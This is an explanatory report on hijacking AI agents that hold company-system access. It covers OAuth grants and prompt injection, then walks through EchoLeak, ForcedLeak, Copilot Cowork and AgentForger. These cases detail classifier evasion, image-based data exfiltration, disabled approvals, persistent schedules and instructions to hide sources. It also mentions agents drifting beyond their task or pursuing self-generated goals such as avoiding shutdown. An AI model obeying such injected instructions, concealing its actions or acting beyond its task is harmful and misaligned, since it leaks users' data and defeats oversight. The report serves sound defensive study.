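# AI Agents with Access to Company Systems: How They Are Hijacked and How Vendors Respond

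## How an AI agent gets access to company systems

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out by calling tools, with little or no approval for each step. Companies use agents to answer mail, look up files, update customer records and open support tickets. An agent needs permission to act in the systems it works with, and it usually uses an employee's permissions or those of a shared account. Anyone who takes control of the agent can use the same permissions. Hijacking an agent means making it use its permissions for an attacker's purposes.

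A chatbot, in the narrow sense, takes a question and returns text, and a person decides what to do with the answer. An agent works in a loop. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes each step as one in which the model receives the user's request, the record of earlier actions and their results, and any stored memory, and produces the next action, which may be a tool call or a message to the user. The result of that action joins the record and the loop runs again. An agent's mistake can therefore take effect before a person reviews it, for example as an email that has already been sent.

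Companies can buy products of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that use connected applications, keep a memory, run on a schedule and continue working while the employee is away. OpenAI's sales team uses one to gather call notes and account research, qualify new leads and draft follow-up emails in a representative's inbox. A connector links an agent product to a business application such as Outlook, Slack or Salesforce. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

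In an invented example, an AI agent works for one sales representative at a wholesaler of laboratory equipment. It reads and sends her mail, opens files that colleagues have shared with her, and reads customer records in the company's sales database. Every morning it goes through the new mail, looks up the senders and answers routine enquiries.

### An OAuth grant, step by step

The representative gives the agent access through OAuth, a standard that uses a token instead of her password. A token is a digital credential that lets software use an account within stated limits. Applications once asked for the password itself, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the drawbacks: the application had to store the password, it gained overly broad access to the account, and the owner could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other application as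 well. OAuth involves four parties. In the example, the representative is the resource owner, the agent product is the client, an authorization server issues the tokens, and a resource server holds the mail.

The grant begins when the representative chooses to connect her mailbox. The agent product sends her browser to the authorization server, where she signs in and sees a consent screen that she can accept or decline. On Microsoft's platform, the screen lists the permissions the application requests and details of its publisher. For many of the more powerful permissions, Microsoft requires consent from an administrator, the person at the company who controls which agents, connectors and permissions employees may use. An administrator can also consent for the whole organisation, in which case employees may see no consent screen.

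Each permission on the screen corresponds to a scope, a stated limit on what a token allows. Reading mail is one scope and sending mail is another. Under Hardt's standard, clients should request the minimum they need, and the server may grant less than they request. But a scope covers a type of action regardless of its purpose, so permission to send mail allows an agent to send a quotation to a customer or the customer list to a stranger. In *Overlaying Governance*, Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li (2026) consider OAuth effective for static services but mismatched to agents, which can generate actions that nobody listed when the user gave consent.

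Once the representative accepts, the authorization server sends a short-lived, single-use code back through her browser. The agent product exchanges the code for an access token, which its software attaches to every request for mail. The common "bearer" type of token works for anyone who has a copy, including a thief. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* keeps a default of one hour because, if someone stole a token that lasted eight hours, the ministry could not end the session until the eight hours had passed.

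The authorization server can also issue a refresh token, so that an agent can run every morning without the representative having to sign in again each hour. The agent product sends this token only to that server, to get new access tokens. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 24 hours by default in applications that run inside a single browser page and 90 days in most other cases, and Microsoft replaces the token at every use. An agent in regular use can therefore keep its access long after the employee last saw a consent screen.

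When the agent calls the mail application, the resource server must check that the token is valid, that it has not expired and that its scope covers the request. Hardt's standard gives the server no way to confirm that the client presenting a token is the one that received it. MCP narrows this gap somewhat. Its authorization rules build on the newer OAuth 2.1. According to *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), these rules tie each token to one MCP server, so it does not work at another. (Dantuluri and Sundi both work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents.) The server still checks only the credential, not the reason for the request or the text that led the model to make it.

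Revocation ends the grant, but not always immediately. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires servers that follow the standard to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, because servers check access tokens in different ways. Some resource servers check each token with the authorization server every time they receive it, so a revoked token fails at the next request. Others accept tokens that contain all the necessary information, without checking with the authorization server. With these servers, an administrator who revokes the sales agent's refresh token stops the agent from renewing its access, but its current access token may keep working until it expires.

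### The three identities an agent can use

So far, the sales agent has acted as the representative. It could instead act through a shared account or with permissions that an administrator grants to the application itself. The choice determines whose permissions limit what the agent can do.

Microsoft calls access through the employee's account delegated access, which requires both the application and the user to be authorised to make the request. A delegated permission called Files.Read.All lets an application read only the files that the signed-in user could open herself, despite the "All" in its name. The application's access therefore depends on who signs in. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* describes an application with permission to update user profiles. It can change every profile in the organisation if an administrator signs in, but an ordinary employee can use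 it to change only her own.

With a shared account, by contrast, somebody connects an account once, and everyone who runs the agent uses that connection without signing in to the application. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* calls this an agent-owned account. It recommends using a service account, which is set up for the task and belongs to no individual, and giving it only the access the agent needs. Builders can connect their personal accounts instead, but OpenAI warns that colleagues who use the agent may then reach the builder's data or trigger actions through the builder's connection. An agent that answers in Slack must use shared connections for all its applications.

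With an application-wide grant, the agent needs no signed-in user. An administrator approves the permission, and the application holds it directly. Microsoft intends this arrangement for services that run in the background. Under this type of grant, Files.Read.All lets the application read any file in the organisation. Excess permissions of this sort strongly affect the size of a loss.

In all three arrangements, a hijacked agent sends the receiving application a valid request. The token is genuine and unexpired, its scope covers the action, and the account or application behind it has the necessary permission. If the sales agent forwards a price list to a competitor, the mail server receives an ordinary send request from a product that the representative approved. A shared account's token gives the server less information, because it identifies the account but not the employee who started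 the run. Ibrahim and Li argue that agents should have their own identities, separate from those of users, so that a system can establish whether a person or an agent is acting and on whose authority.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can misuse these permissions without stealing a token, through prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email, a web page, a shared document or the output of another tool, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

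The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains why this works. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email from a stranger as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the data to the database separately from the command. Language models have no equally dependable separation. A developer can mark the email as untrusted or tell the model to ignore instructions inside it, but the marking and the warning are more text in the same sequence. They make the attack less likely to succeed but do not rule it out, and because models do not always respond to the same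 input in the same way, an email that fails once may work on another attempt.

An agent that never followed instructions in outside content would be useless for much of its work. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to follow a recipe from a website. The oven temperature is an instruction from an unknown source, and the user wants the agent to obey it. They therefore count an event as indirect prompt injection, their name for the attack through outside content, only when an instruction from an unauthenticated source caused the agent's action and that action does not serve the user's task. Both conditions are hard to establish while an agent is running. Tracing an action back to the input that caused it is an unsolved problem in the study of how models work internally, and whether an action serves a task is a judgement that software can only approximate.

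Even in theory, it is hard to define which outside instructions an agent may follow. In another of Siu and colleagues' examples, a recipe page names a particular payment card, and an agent ordering ingredients uses it. They call this a security violation because only the user may choose the card. Yet under their formal rule, following an outside instruction is not a violation if the resulting action serves the task, and they say this purchase does. The sales agent would meet such cases daily. A customer's email asking for the quotation to go to a different address can have the same wording whether it is a normal request or the start of a fraud.

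Security writers use the term "prompt injection" in different ways. Siu and colleagues also describe direct prompt injection, in which the authenticated user tries to override the developer's instructions. This differs from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to make the model produce forbidden output, such as instructions for a weapon. Willison complains that developers who confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection dismiss the subject as a matter of embarrassing answers and overlook the danger to their users' data.

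### The confused deputy

Security researchers called the underlying problem the "confused deputy" long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

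Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part of the compiler that wrote debugging output had been correct until somebody gave the program the extra permission. He traced the fault to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own permission, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. The term "confused deputy" now commonly means a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by somebody who lacks that authority.

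Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to give. This remedy works only partly for agents, because an agent may take direction from any sentence it reads, while a compiler takes a file name at one known point.

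The term "confused deputy" now covers two situations that call for different protection. In one, an outsider gets the agent to use the user's authority for the outsider's benefit. For example, a stranger emails a sales representative, her agent reads the message, and the agent sends the stranger customer records that she is allowed to read but the stranger is not. Dantuluri and Sundi use the term for this case, in which the agent is authorised to act but nobody with authority intended the action.

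In the other situation, a user acts through an agent that has greater authority. Siu and colleagues define the confused deputy as a case where the agent may access a resource but the authenticated user may not. In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work and answers the question. The request needs no hidden text, and the employee may not know that the data is off limits. Hardy's story is closer to this situation, since the person who named the billing file was an ordinary user of the compiler.

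If the agent uses the employee's own account, the personnel database applies her access rights and blocks the salary request. Using her account doesn't protect against the stranger's email, because the agent carries out the stranger's instructions with those same rights. A shared account or an application-wide grant with more access than the employee has leaves the company open to both the salary request and the email attack.

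### Three conditions for data theft

An outsider who can influence an agent can steal data only if the agent also has access to private data and a way to send it out. Willison calls the combination of three capabilities the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He says an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that has all three. Exfiltration is the movement of data out of an organisation without permission.

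The sales agent meets all three conditions through its mail connector alone. The mailbox holds private correspondence, anyone who knows the address can send text to it, and the agent can send replies. The other two connectors give the agent access to more private data. Removing its permission to send mail would only partly reduce the risk, because Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a possible way for data to leak, including one that only loads an image or offers a link for the user to click. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) discusses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could be exploited through such links and images.

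Companies can assemble the combination without noticing. Willison objects to MCP because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources, so that one tool provides access to private data, another brings in untrusted content and a third can send data out. Each tool's maker may have secured its own product but cannot control which other tools users combine it with.

His test concerns only theft. An agent with no route to the outside can still do damage on an attacker's behalf by deleting files or altering records. Siu and colleagues list deleting production data and redirecting payments among an attacker's possible aims. Approval settings, which make an agent ask before it changes anything, address some of these cases.

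### Agents that exceed their task

Some unwanted actions involve no attacker. Siu and colleagues describe an agent whose user has asked it to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe recommends a brand of pan, and the agent adds a new skillet to the shopping basket. They call this task drift, because the agent widened its own task without being told to. An agent can also keep to its task but use unsuitable means, which they call capability misuse. For example, an agent asked to suggest recipes searches the user's medical records for dietary restrictions. They consider agentic misalignment more serious. In these cases, an agent pursues an objective that it generated itself, such as avoiding a shutdown.

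The sales agent might also offer a customer a discount that nobody approved, because many of the old emails it has read mention discounts. Unlike in a hijacking, nobody has injected instructions, so a filter that looks for them would find nothing to remove. The receiving application cannot distinguish the two cases, because it gets a valid token and an action within scope, just as it would if a stranger's email had prompted the offer. To find out which happened, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read before it acted.

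## How an outsider's text makes an agent leak data

An outsider's text causes a leak only if five steps happen in order. The outsider puts the text where an agent can read it (placement), and the agent loads it while working on a task (retrieval). The model then follows the text's instructions (obedience) and gathers data that the outsider could not see (collection). Finally, some program sends that data to a computer the outsider controls (exit). Vendors put protections at several of these steps, and any one that works stops the leak.

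### Where outsiders can put text

Strangers can put text in the sales representative's calendar almost as easily as in her mailbox. Many calendar programs show an invitation before she accepts it, and an agent that prepares her for tomorrow's meetings reads its title and description. Companies also invite text from strangers through contact forms and support tickets. Suppliers and customers write in shared documents, which an agent may find in a search months later, when nobody remembers who wrote which paragraph.

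These routes differ in how well they show where the text came from. An email still carries its sender's address when the agent reads it, but a web form copies a visitor's text into the company's customer database, next to fields that employees filled in. A white paper by Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, treats attacks through such trusted data as a separate pattern, according to the summary in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026).

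Some text reaches the agent as part of its setup. A tool description explains what a tool does and when the model should use it. A skill file holds instructions for one kind of task, such as writing a weekly summary, and users often download these files from the internet. Coding agents also read instruction files in the folder where they work. Forever Security, which sells software against such attacks, found a malicious instruction file on a customer's computer, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Nobody knew how the file had got there, but a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything. OpenAI's coding agent Codex follows an instruction file in that folder if the user has worked there before. In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of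 attempts.

### How data gets out

The obvious way to get data out is through a tool that sends it, such as a mail connector. Products often ask the user for approval before an agent uses such a tool. All three attacks described below used a less obvious way, the display of the agent's own output.

Many agents write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which a browser or chat program turns into a formatted page. When the page includes an image, the program requests it from the address given. An address can carry extra text at the end, and the server can record the full address. If a model writes an image address that ends with a customer's phone number, the server's owner receives the number even if no image exists. The user sees a broken image or nothing unusual.

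A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it. Security researchers call an attack one-click if the victim must follow a single link, and zero-click if it needs no action beyond normal use of the product. Replacing a link with an image can therefore turn a one-click attack into a zero-click one.

Browsers can block unwanted images using a content security policy, which is sent with a web page and lists the domains from which the browser may load images and other material. The browser checks the domain in an address against the list, but it doesn't check the data at the end of the address or whether a listed domain has changed hands. The policy also doesn't control what a listed server does after it receives the request. Some services fetch an outside address on a user's behalf, for example to prepare a preview. That second request comes from the vendor's server, so the browser's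 policy doesn't apply to it.

Agents can also leak data through messages and public posts. A chat program may load the images in a message as soon as somebody opens it. Noma's white paper describes an attack called ContextCrush, in which a developer asked a coding agent for help and the agent fetched documentation that an attacker had altered. Hidden instructions in the documentation led the agent to read files on the developer's computer and copy them into an attacker-controlled issue, a type of discussion page on the code-sharing site GitHub, while the developer saw what looked like ordinary coding help.

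### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. For each question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, and includes the passages that seem relevant in the text it gives the model. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, Copilot could not send email on its own at the time. This made it more limited than the agents OpenAI now sells, but it searched private data without asking for approval at each step, which was enough for the attack.

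Aim Security, a firm that sells protection for AI applications, found the flaw. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains the attack from the perspective of the researchers who built it. The attacker in their scenario had no account at the target company and could not query Copilot. The attacker could only email an employee, from any address.

**Retrieval.** An email in the mailbox has no effect until Copilot retrieves it to answer a question. Search systems like Copilot's commonly convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A short email about one subject would be retrieved only for questions about that subject. The researchers wanted theirs to be retrieved for many questions, so they considered sending several emails or one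 long email that the search system would divide into passages.

They also tested whether random spelling changes could make copies of the same instructions score as different in meaning. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, on a scale where identical texts score 1. That was lower than the score for a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. But they did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so they could not aim the copies precisely. Instead, they used a simpler method, one long email that repeated the instructions under headings on common office subjects, such as onboarding and leave of absence. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no retrieval rate, so it is unknown how likely a given employee was to trigger the attack in a normal week.

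**The injection filter.** Microsoft ran a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, to catch injected instructions before they reached Copilot's main model. The researchers got past it with an email that seemed to instruct the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Office mail is full of requests to compile, check or forward something, so it is hard for a classifier to tell this email from the rest.

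**Collection.** The email contained an instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in the model's context. An outsider could thus use Copilot to select data from inside the company, which Aim calls an "LLM scope violation". An older term for a program tricked into misusing its access is "confused deputy". The leak could include anything in the context: the earlier conversation, passages Copilot had fetched for the question, and details such as the user's name and organisation. It did not automatically include the whole mailbox. An employee who asked about a planned acquisition would therefore have exposed more than one who asked about the canteen.

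**The link filter.** Microsoft's filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but only if the address directly followed the link text. Markdown also lets the address stand elsewhere in the answer under a label, and the filter missed links written that way. The researchers used this form in a working one-click attack, in which the employee would deliver the data by clicking a link. Markdown images have the same two forms and the filter had the same gap, so the researchers replaced the link with an image, which the browser would request without a click.

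Microsoft's content security policy still stopped the browser from loading an image from the attacker's domain, which was not on the list of permitted domains. The researchers searched the permitted domains for a service that would forward a request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A preview service in Teams did not require this. The browser sent its request to Teams, which the policy allowed, and a Microsoft server then requested the attacker's URL, which ended with the stolen data.

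Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, which might have led the employee to the strange email. But the attacker had written in the email that its recipient should not mention it, citing compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of its sources. Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have seen something that looked just like a broken link or image.

Aim's researchers got past the injection filter by changing their phrasing. The content security policy was harder to get around, and they needed a conventional security flaw to do it. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of someone using prompt injection to steal concrete data from an AI product in commercial use. The researchers took the data themselves. Aim knew of no affected customers, and Microsoft fixed its servers before Aim published.

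### ForcedLeak: a web form and an expired domain

Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building agents that work with customer records. Many Salesforce customers also use Web-to-Lead, a feature that puts a contact form on a company's website and saves each submission as a lead, a record of a potential customer. Anyone who visits the site can therefore add text to the company's customer database. Noma tested what would happen if a visitor used the form to write to the agent. *ForcedLeak*, a forum post by Nytro (2025), reproduces Noma's report in full.

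The researchers began by asking Agentforce what colour red and yellow make. It answered "Orange", which showed that it would handle requests unrelated to Salesforce data. They then looked for a form field with room for instructions. The first name field allowed 40 characters and the email address field 80, but the description field allowed 42,000.

The text a visitor submits through the form stays in the database and has no effect until an employee asks Agentforce about that lead, perhaps weeks later. In Noma's test, the employee asked the agent to look up the lead by name, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The description field contained a short numbered list of requests. Two were harmless, another was for the email addresses of the company's leads, and the last was for an image whose URL included those email addresses. Agentforce queried the database and included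 the image in its reply.

The employee's wording made the agent easier to hijack, because she had told it to answer a stranger's questions and the injected text consisted largely of questions. Noma calls her request realistic, which it is for a sales team, but gives no results for a vaguer request, such as a summary of the lead. The test shows that the attack was possible under a plausible instruction, but Noma does not report how often it succeeded.

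Salesforce's content security policy should have stopped the image from loading. However, one domain on the policy's list of allowed domains had expired and was for sale. Noma bought it for $5 and set up a server that recorded every request. Because the policy still listed the domain, the browser sent the request, and the email addresses arrived in Noma's records. They were in the URL that the browser requested, not in the image itself, although The Hacker News (2025) describes the data as leaving in the form of a PNG image.

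Noma's published test retrieved the email addresses of leads. Noma says an attacker might have taken much more, including sales plans, internal communications and records going back years, but it inferred this from what an agent in Salesforce can usually read. The loss would have depended on the permissions each customer had given its agent.

Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, calls the flaw a classic case of his lethal trifecta, with the data leaving through an image. Salesforce took back the domain, corrected its list and stopped Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses. The company confirmed this last change in a statement to Infosecurity Magazine, reported in *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

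### Copilot Cowork: a message that needed no approval

Copilot Cowork acts more independently than the Copilot targeted in the EchoLeak attack. It carries out tasks across Microsoft 365 with the user's permissions, and it can send messages. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. In May 2026 the AI security firm PromptArmor reported an exception in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Cowork sent messages addressed to the user without asking for permission, and users had no setting to change this.

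The exception for messages to oneself could let data leak because such a message could contain images from outside websites, which Outlook and Teams requested when the user opened it. The exception is understandable, since a message to oneself does not seem to disclose anything.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the victim kept files with financial and personal data in Microsoft's SharePoint or OneDrive storage. She uploaded a skill file she had found online. Cowork loads skills automatically from a folder in the user's OneDrive, so administrators have little oversight of them. When she later asked Cowork to review her week's work, it used the skill. Five of the skill's 81 lines contained the attacker's instructions, which presented an outside website as a service that would produce document previews for the review.

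To obtain the previews, Cowork requested a pre-authenticated download link for each file. These links include permission to download, so they work for anyone who has them. Cowork put the links inside image addresses that pointed to the attacker's website and posted the summary to the user in Teams. When she opened the message, her program requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker. The attacker could then download the complete files.

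The user had little chance of noticing, because Cowork's list of the actions it took did not show the content of the Teams message, even when she clicked on that action.

PromptArmor ran the attack five times, and it succeeded every time. Five trials are too few to establish that it nearly always works. If the true success rate were 60%, five successes in a row would still occur about 8% of the time, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from roughly 48% to 100%. The same team ran all five trials with the same skill file, so the results also don't establish that another skill would work as well. They do show convincingly that the attack worked more than occasionally in that setup.

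PromptArmor adds that the wording of the user's request made no difference as long as Cowork used the skill. The first tests used an automatic setting that chose between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same text also worked when the researchers selected Opus 4.7, the more advanced model. Opus searched more thoroughly for recent documents and so leaked more of them. PromptArmor does not break down the five trials by model.

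Unlike EchoLeak, this attack required the victim to find the poisoned skill and upload it. PromptArmor argues that the injected text could equally come from a web page or a connected MCP server, but its demonstration used the skill file. The researchers treat the leak more as a design risk than as a single bug, since each part of Cowork worked as intended.

### The three conditions in each case

All three attacks depended on the full lethal trifecta, but they met its conditions in different ways.

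| Attack | Private data | Outsider's text | Route to the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Passages from mail, files and chats in Copilot's context | An email to an employee | An image request passed on by a Teams server |
| ForcedLeak | Leads in the Salesforce database | The description field of a web form | An image request to an expired domain |
| Copilot Cowork | Files the user could open in SharePoint and OneDrive | A skill file the user uploaded | Image requests from a Teams message to the user |

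An administrator who checked these products for the trifecta by listing their tools could have missed the last condition, a route to the outside, every time. Each agent wrote an image into its output, and the browser or chat program displaying that output made the damaging request. The agents themselves sent no messages to outside addresses. A check for routes to the outside therefore has to cover the programs that display an agent's answers as well as the tools the agent can call.

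Salesforce's repair left two of the conditions in place. Strangers can still write in a web form, and Agentforce still reads customer records, because the product would have little purpose otherwise. Customers are therefore protected only as long as the agent has no other way to send data out. AI tools often come with all three conditions. Help Net Security reports that Noma, which sells protection against this combination, studied hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills. It found that half of the MCP servers able to communicate externally also took in untrusted text and had access to sensitive data.

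### Poisoned tool descriptions and skills

An agent that connects to an MCP server receives descriptions of all the server's tools. Tool poisoning means placing an attacker's instructions in one of these descriptions. The attack can succeed even if the tool works as advertised and the user never calls it, because the model can act on the description as soon as it reads it.

In August 2026 an unknown attacker tried to write false tool definitions to a decoy MCP server, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty*. The decoy was one of tens of thousands of sensors that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs to imitate vulnerable systems. Hidden text in the definitions would have made a connected agent send login credentials to an outside server, write ransomware or ignore its safety rules. It also included an instruction to keep the text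 from the user, as the EchoLeak email had in a more polite form. AWS believes the attacker was only testing the technique. No agent loaded the definitions. The attacker never registered them with the server and deleted the files afterwards.

A skill gives an attacker more room than a tool description because it consists of a text file, often with scripts. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) therefore separates attacks through a skill's code from attacks through its instructions. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the agent loads the body of the file when it judges the skill relevant to a request. The attacker's instructions are then in the agent's context alongside the legitimate ones. The paper cites an experiment in which three lines of text were enough to redirect an agent.

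Skills are harder to filter than email. An instruction to an AI system is suspicious in a message from a stranger, but a skill consists of such instructions. A filter has to decide whether a step, such as sending a document to a preview service, fits the skill's purpose. The skill's author also writes the description of that purpose and can word it so that the step looks normal.

Even a harmless skill can bring in hostile text if it sends the agent to a web page for further instructions, because whoever controls the page can change it later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, about one in eight, referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. Users had installed them 6.7 million times. The survey counted skills that could be exploited this way, and a reference does no harm until somebody puts harmful text on the page.

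Users mostly get skills and MCP servers through channels built for ordinary software. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *package security problems for ai agents* that publishers distribute them through package registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, so they are exposed to the same risks from stolen maintainer accounts and malicious uploads. According to Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, the security firm AIR tested how far a skill could spread by publishing a harmless fake, which got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR claimed that the fake reached 26,000 agents, but it is the only source for that count.

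After an incident, a poisoned skill is also harder to trace than a misused tool. Noma points out that defenders can record what an agent sends to an MCP server and what the server returns. With a skill, they can see when the agent loaded it and what the agent did later, but they can only guess which sentence in the skill caused the action. Skills have one advantage over MCP servers, which is that they are usually static files that change only when somebody updates them. Many agents fetch the newest version of an MCP server each time they start, so a publisher can turn a harmless server into a malicious one.

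### The Ox Security study

Between July and October 2026, Ox Security, which sells tools for checking software components, examined 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. The researchers flagged suspicious components and sorted them by type of threat. Infosecurity Magazine covered the results from Ox's report, *Plug and Pray*.

Among the flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that runs during installation or when another program loads the component. Among the flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44% of the skills. Since that is more than 26%, Ox must have counted some of these instructions in a category other than prompt injection, but Infosecurity Magazine does not explain the categories.

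These are percentages of the components Ox had already judged suspicious, not of all skills or servers. If, hypothetically, Ox had examined 10,000 skills and flagged 100, prompt injection in 26% of the flagged skills would mean 26 skills, or 0.26% of the total. If Ox had flagged 1,000, the same 26% would mean 2.6% of the total. Infosecurity Magazine does not report how many components Ox flagged or how the 542,207 divide among the four sources, so readers cannot calculate the overall rate from its article.

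Ox's remaining figures concern how far a buyer can check an MCP server. Ox could identify a source owner for 70% of the servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It found that 67% ran on the publisher's own computers, where outsiders cannot verify which code is running. It also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, so there was no clean version to compare them with. The 82% must refer only to flagged servers, but the article does not make clear which servers the 70% and 67% are based on.

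An audit by Snyk, which also sells security tools, shows how much the share of problematic skills depends on what is counted. Snyk reported at least one security flaw in 1,467 skills, or 36.82% of those it scanned, which implies a total of about 4,000. But its definition of a flaw included careless handling of passwords and exposure to risky outside content. Human reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads, which comes to about 2% of the total if each was in a different skill.

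Automated counts of suspicious patterns need similar care. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found 18 skills with instructions to transmit data from the agent's context and 89 with scripts that send data to outside addresses without the user's consent. One of its examples posts an alert, including the computer's name, to a web address, which an ordinary monitoring tool might also do.

Studies of confirmed attacks differ from Ox's account. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) classified 82 hidden malicious skills by the attacker's goal. It counted 34 malicious installers, which put harmful programs on the user's computer, and only 2 cases of prompt injection. According to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026), researchers at the security vendor Acronis identified more than 575 malicious skills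 for OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. These skills posed as useful tools and delivered trojans, cryptocurrency miners and programs that steal information.

The disagreement probably comes partly from definitions. A skill has no installation routine like an npm package's, so its harmful program usually starts when the agent or the user follows a setup step described in the text. One researcher can count that as malicious code and another as a malicious instruction. Ox's 0% therefore does not rule out malware in skills, and a scanner that looks only for code that runs at installation will probably miss the skills Ox flagged.

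## How attackers keep control of an agent and reach others

In the attacks on Copilot and Agentforce, the attacker wrote every instruction in advance and could not respond to what the agent found. Researchers have since shown that an attacker can keep control for longer by scheduling the agent to run, opening a live channel to it or planting a false entry in its memory. A hijacked agent can also change the victim's accounts so that the attacker no longer needs the agent, or send messages that spread the attack to other people and agents.

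### AgentForger: an agent that took orders by email

ChatGPT's Agent Builder lets an employee create a workspace agent by describing it in a chat. She normally explains the task, connects applications, decides which actions need her approval, tests the agent and publishes it. In July 2026 Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, published an attack called AgentForger. After the victim clicked one link, the Builder carried out these steps on the attacker's instructions.

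The attack was a form of cross-site request forgery (CSRF). When a user signs in to a website, the site stores a small piece of data called a cookie in her browser. The browser attaches the cookie to later requests so that she does not have to sign in each time. It can do this even when the request comes from a link in a stranger's email, and the site then receives a request that she never meant to make but that carries her cookie. Websites usually prevent this by requiring a secret value that only their own pages contain, or by asking the user to confirm before anything changes.

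The Builder did neither. Its web address could include an opening prompt, which the Builder submitted as soon as the page loaded, as if the user had typed it. An attacker could therefore put a complete set of instructions in a link to OpenAI's genuine website.

The attack worked only if the victim was logged in to ChatGPT, had access to workspace agents and had already connected at least one application, such as Outlook or Slack. She had given her consent to ChatGPT rather than to a particular agent, so a new agent could use the same connections without showing her another consent screen. The attacker told the Builder in the prompt to attach only applications she had already connected, because she would have had to approve a new connection.

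The prompt also had the Builder turn off approvals. By default, a workspace agent asks before it sends mail or changes anything. The Builder could change this setting on a written instruction, and it switched Outlook to "Never ask". The Builder then published the agent and ran it in Preview Mode, which, despite its name, carries out real actions in the connected accounts.

To keep the agent running, the Builder created several hourly schedules, each offset from the last by five minutes, so that together they started the agent every five minutes. Press accounts that give the interval as either an hour or five minutes are describing the same arrangement.

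Each time it ran, the agent looked in the victim's mailbox for messages from the attacker's address with an agreed word in the subject line. It carried out the instructions in them and emailed back the results. This would continue even if the victim closed the Builder and never clicked anything again. Zenity Labs claims that she would have had no sign of this, although the instructions arrived in her own inbox and Zenity does not describe any attempt to hide them.

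The forged agent was set up to obey the attacker's emails, so a filter that looks for instructions that conflict with an agent's task would not have flagged them. In the EchoLeak attack, by contrast, a stranger's email had to pass as ordinary office mail.

Zenity tested the agent by emailing it a series of tasks. The agent mapped the organisation's people and projects and searched Slack for passwords. Zenity had worded the password request as a graded technical challenge for data protection software, but does not say whether a plainer request would have failed. In another test, the agent posted a Teams message from the victim's account asking colleagues to confirm their logins on a fake Microsoft page. Employees who distrust email from strangers may well trust a message from a colleague's real account.

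Zenity's press release, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), claims that such phishing created more compromised agents, but the technical account shows only the message and the fake login page. An attacker could instead have sent colleagues another AgentForger link, which would have created a forged agent for anyone who clicked it and met the three conditions. Zenity's published tests do not include that step.

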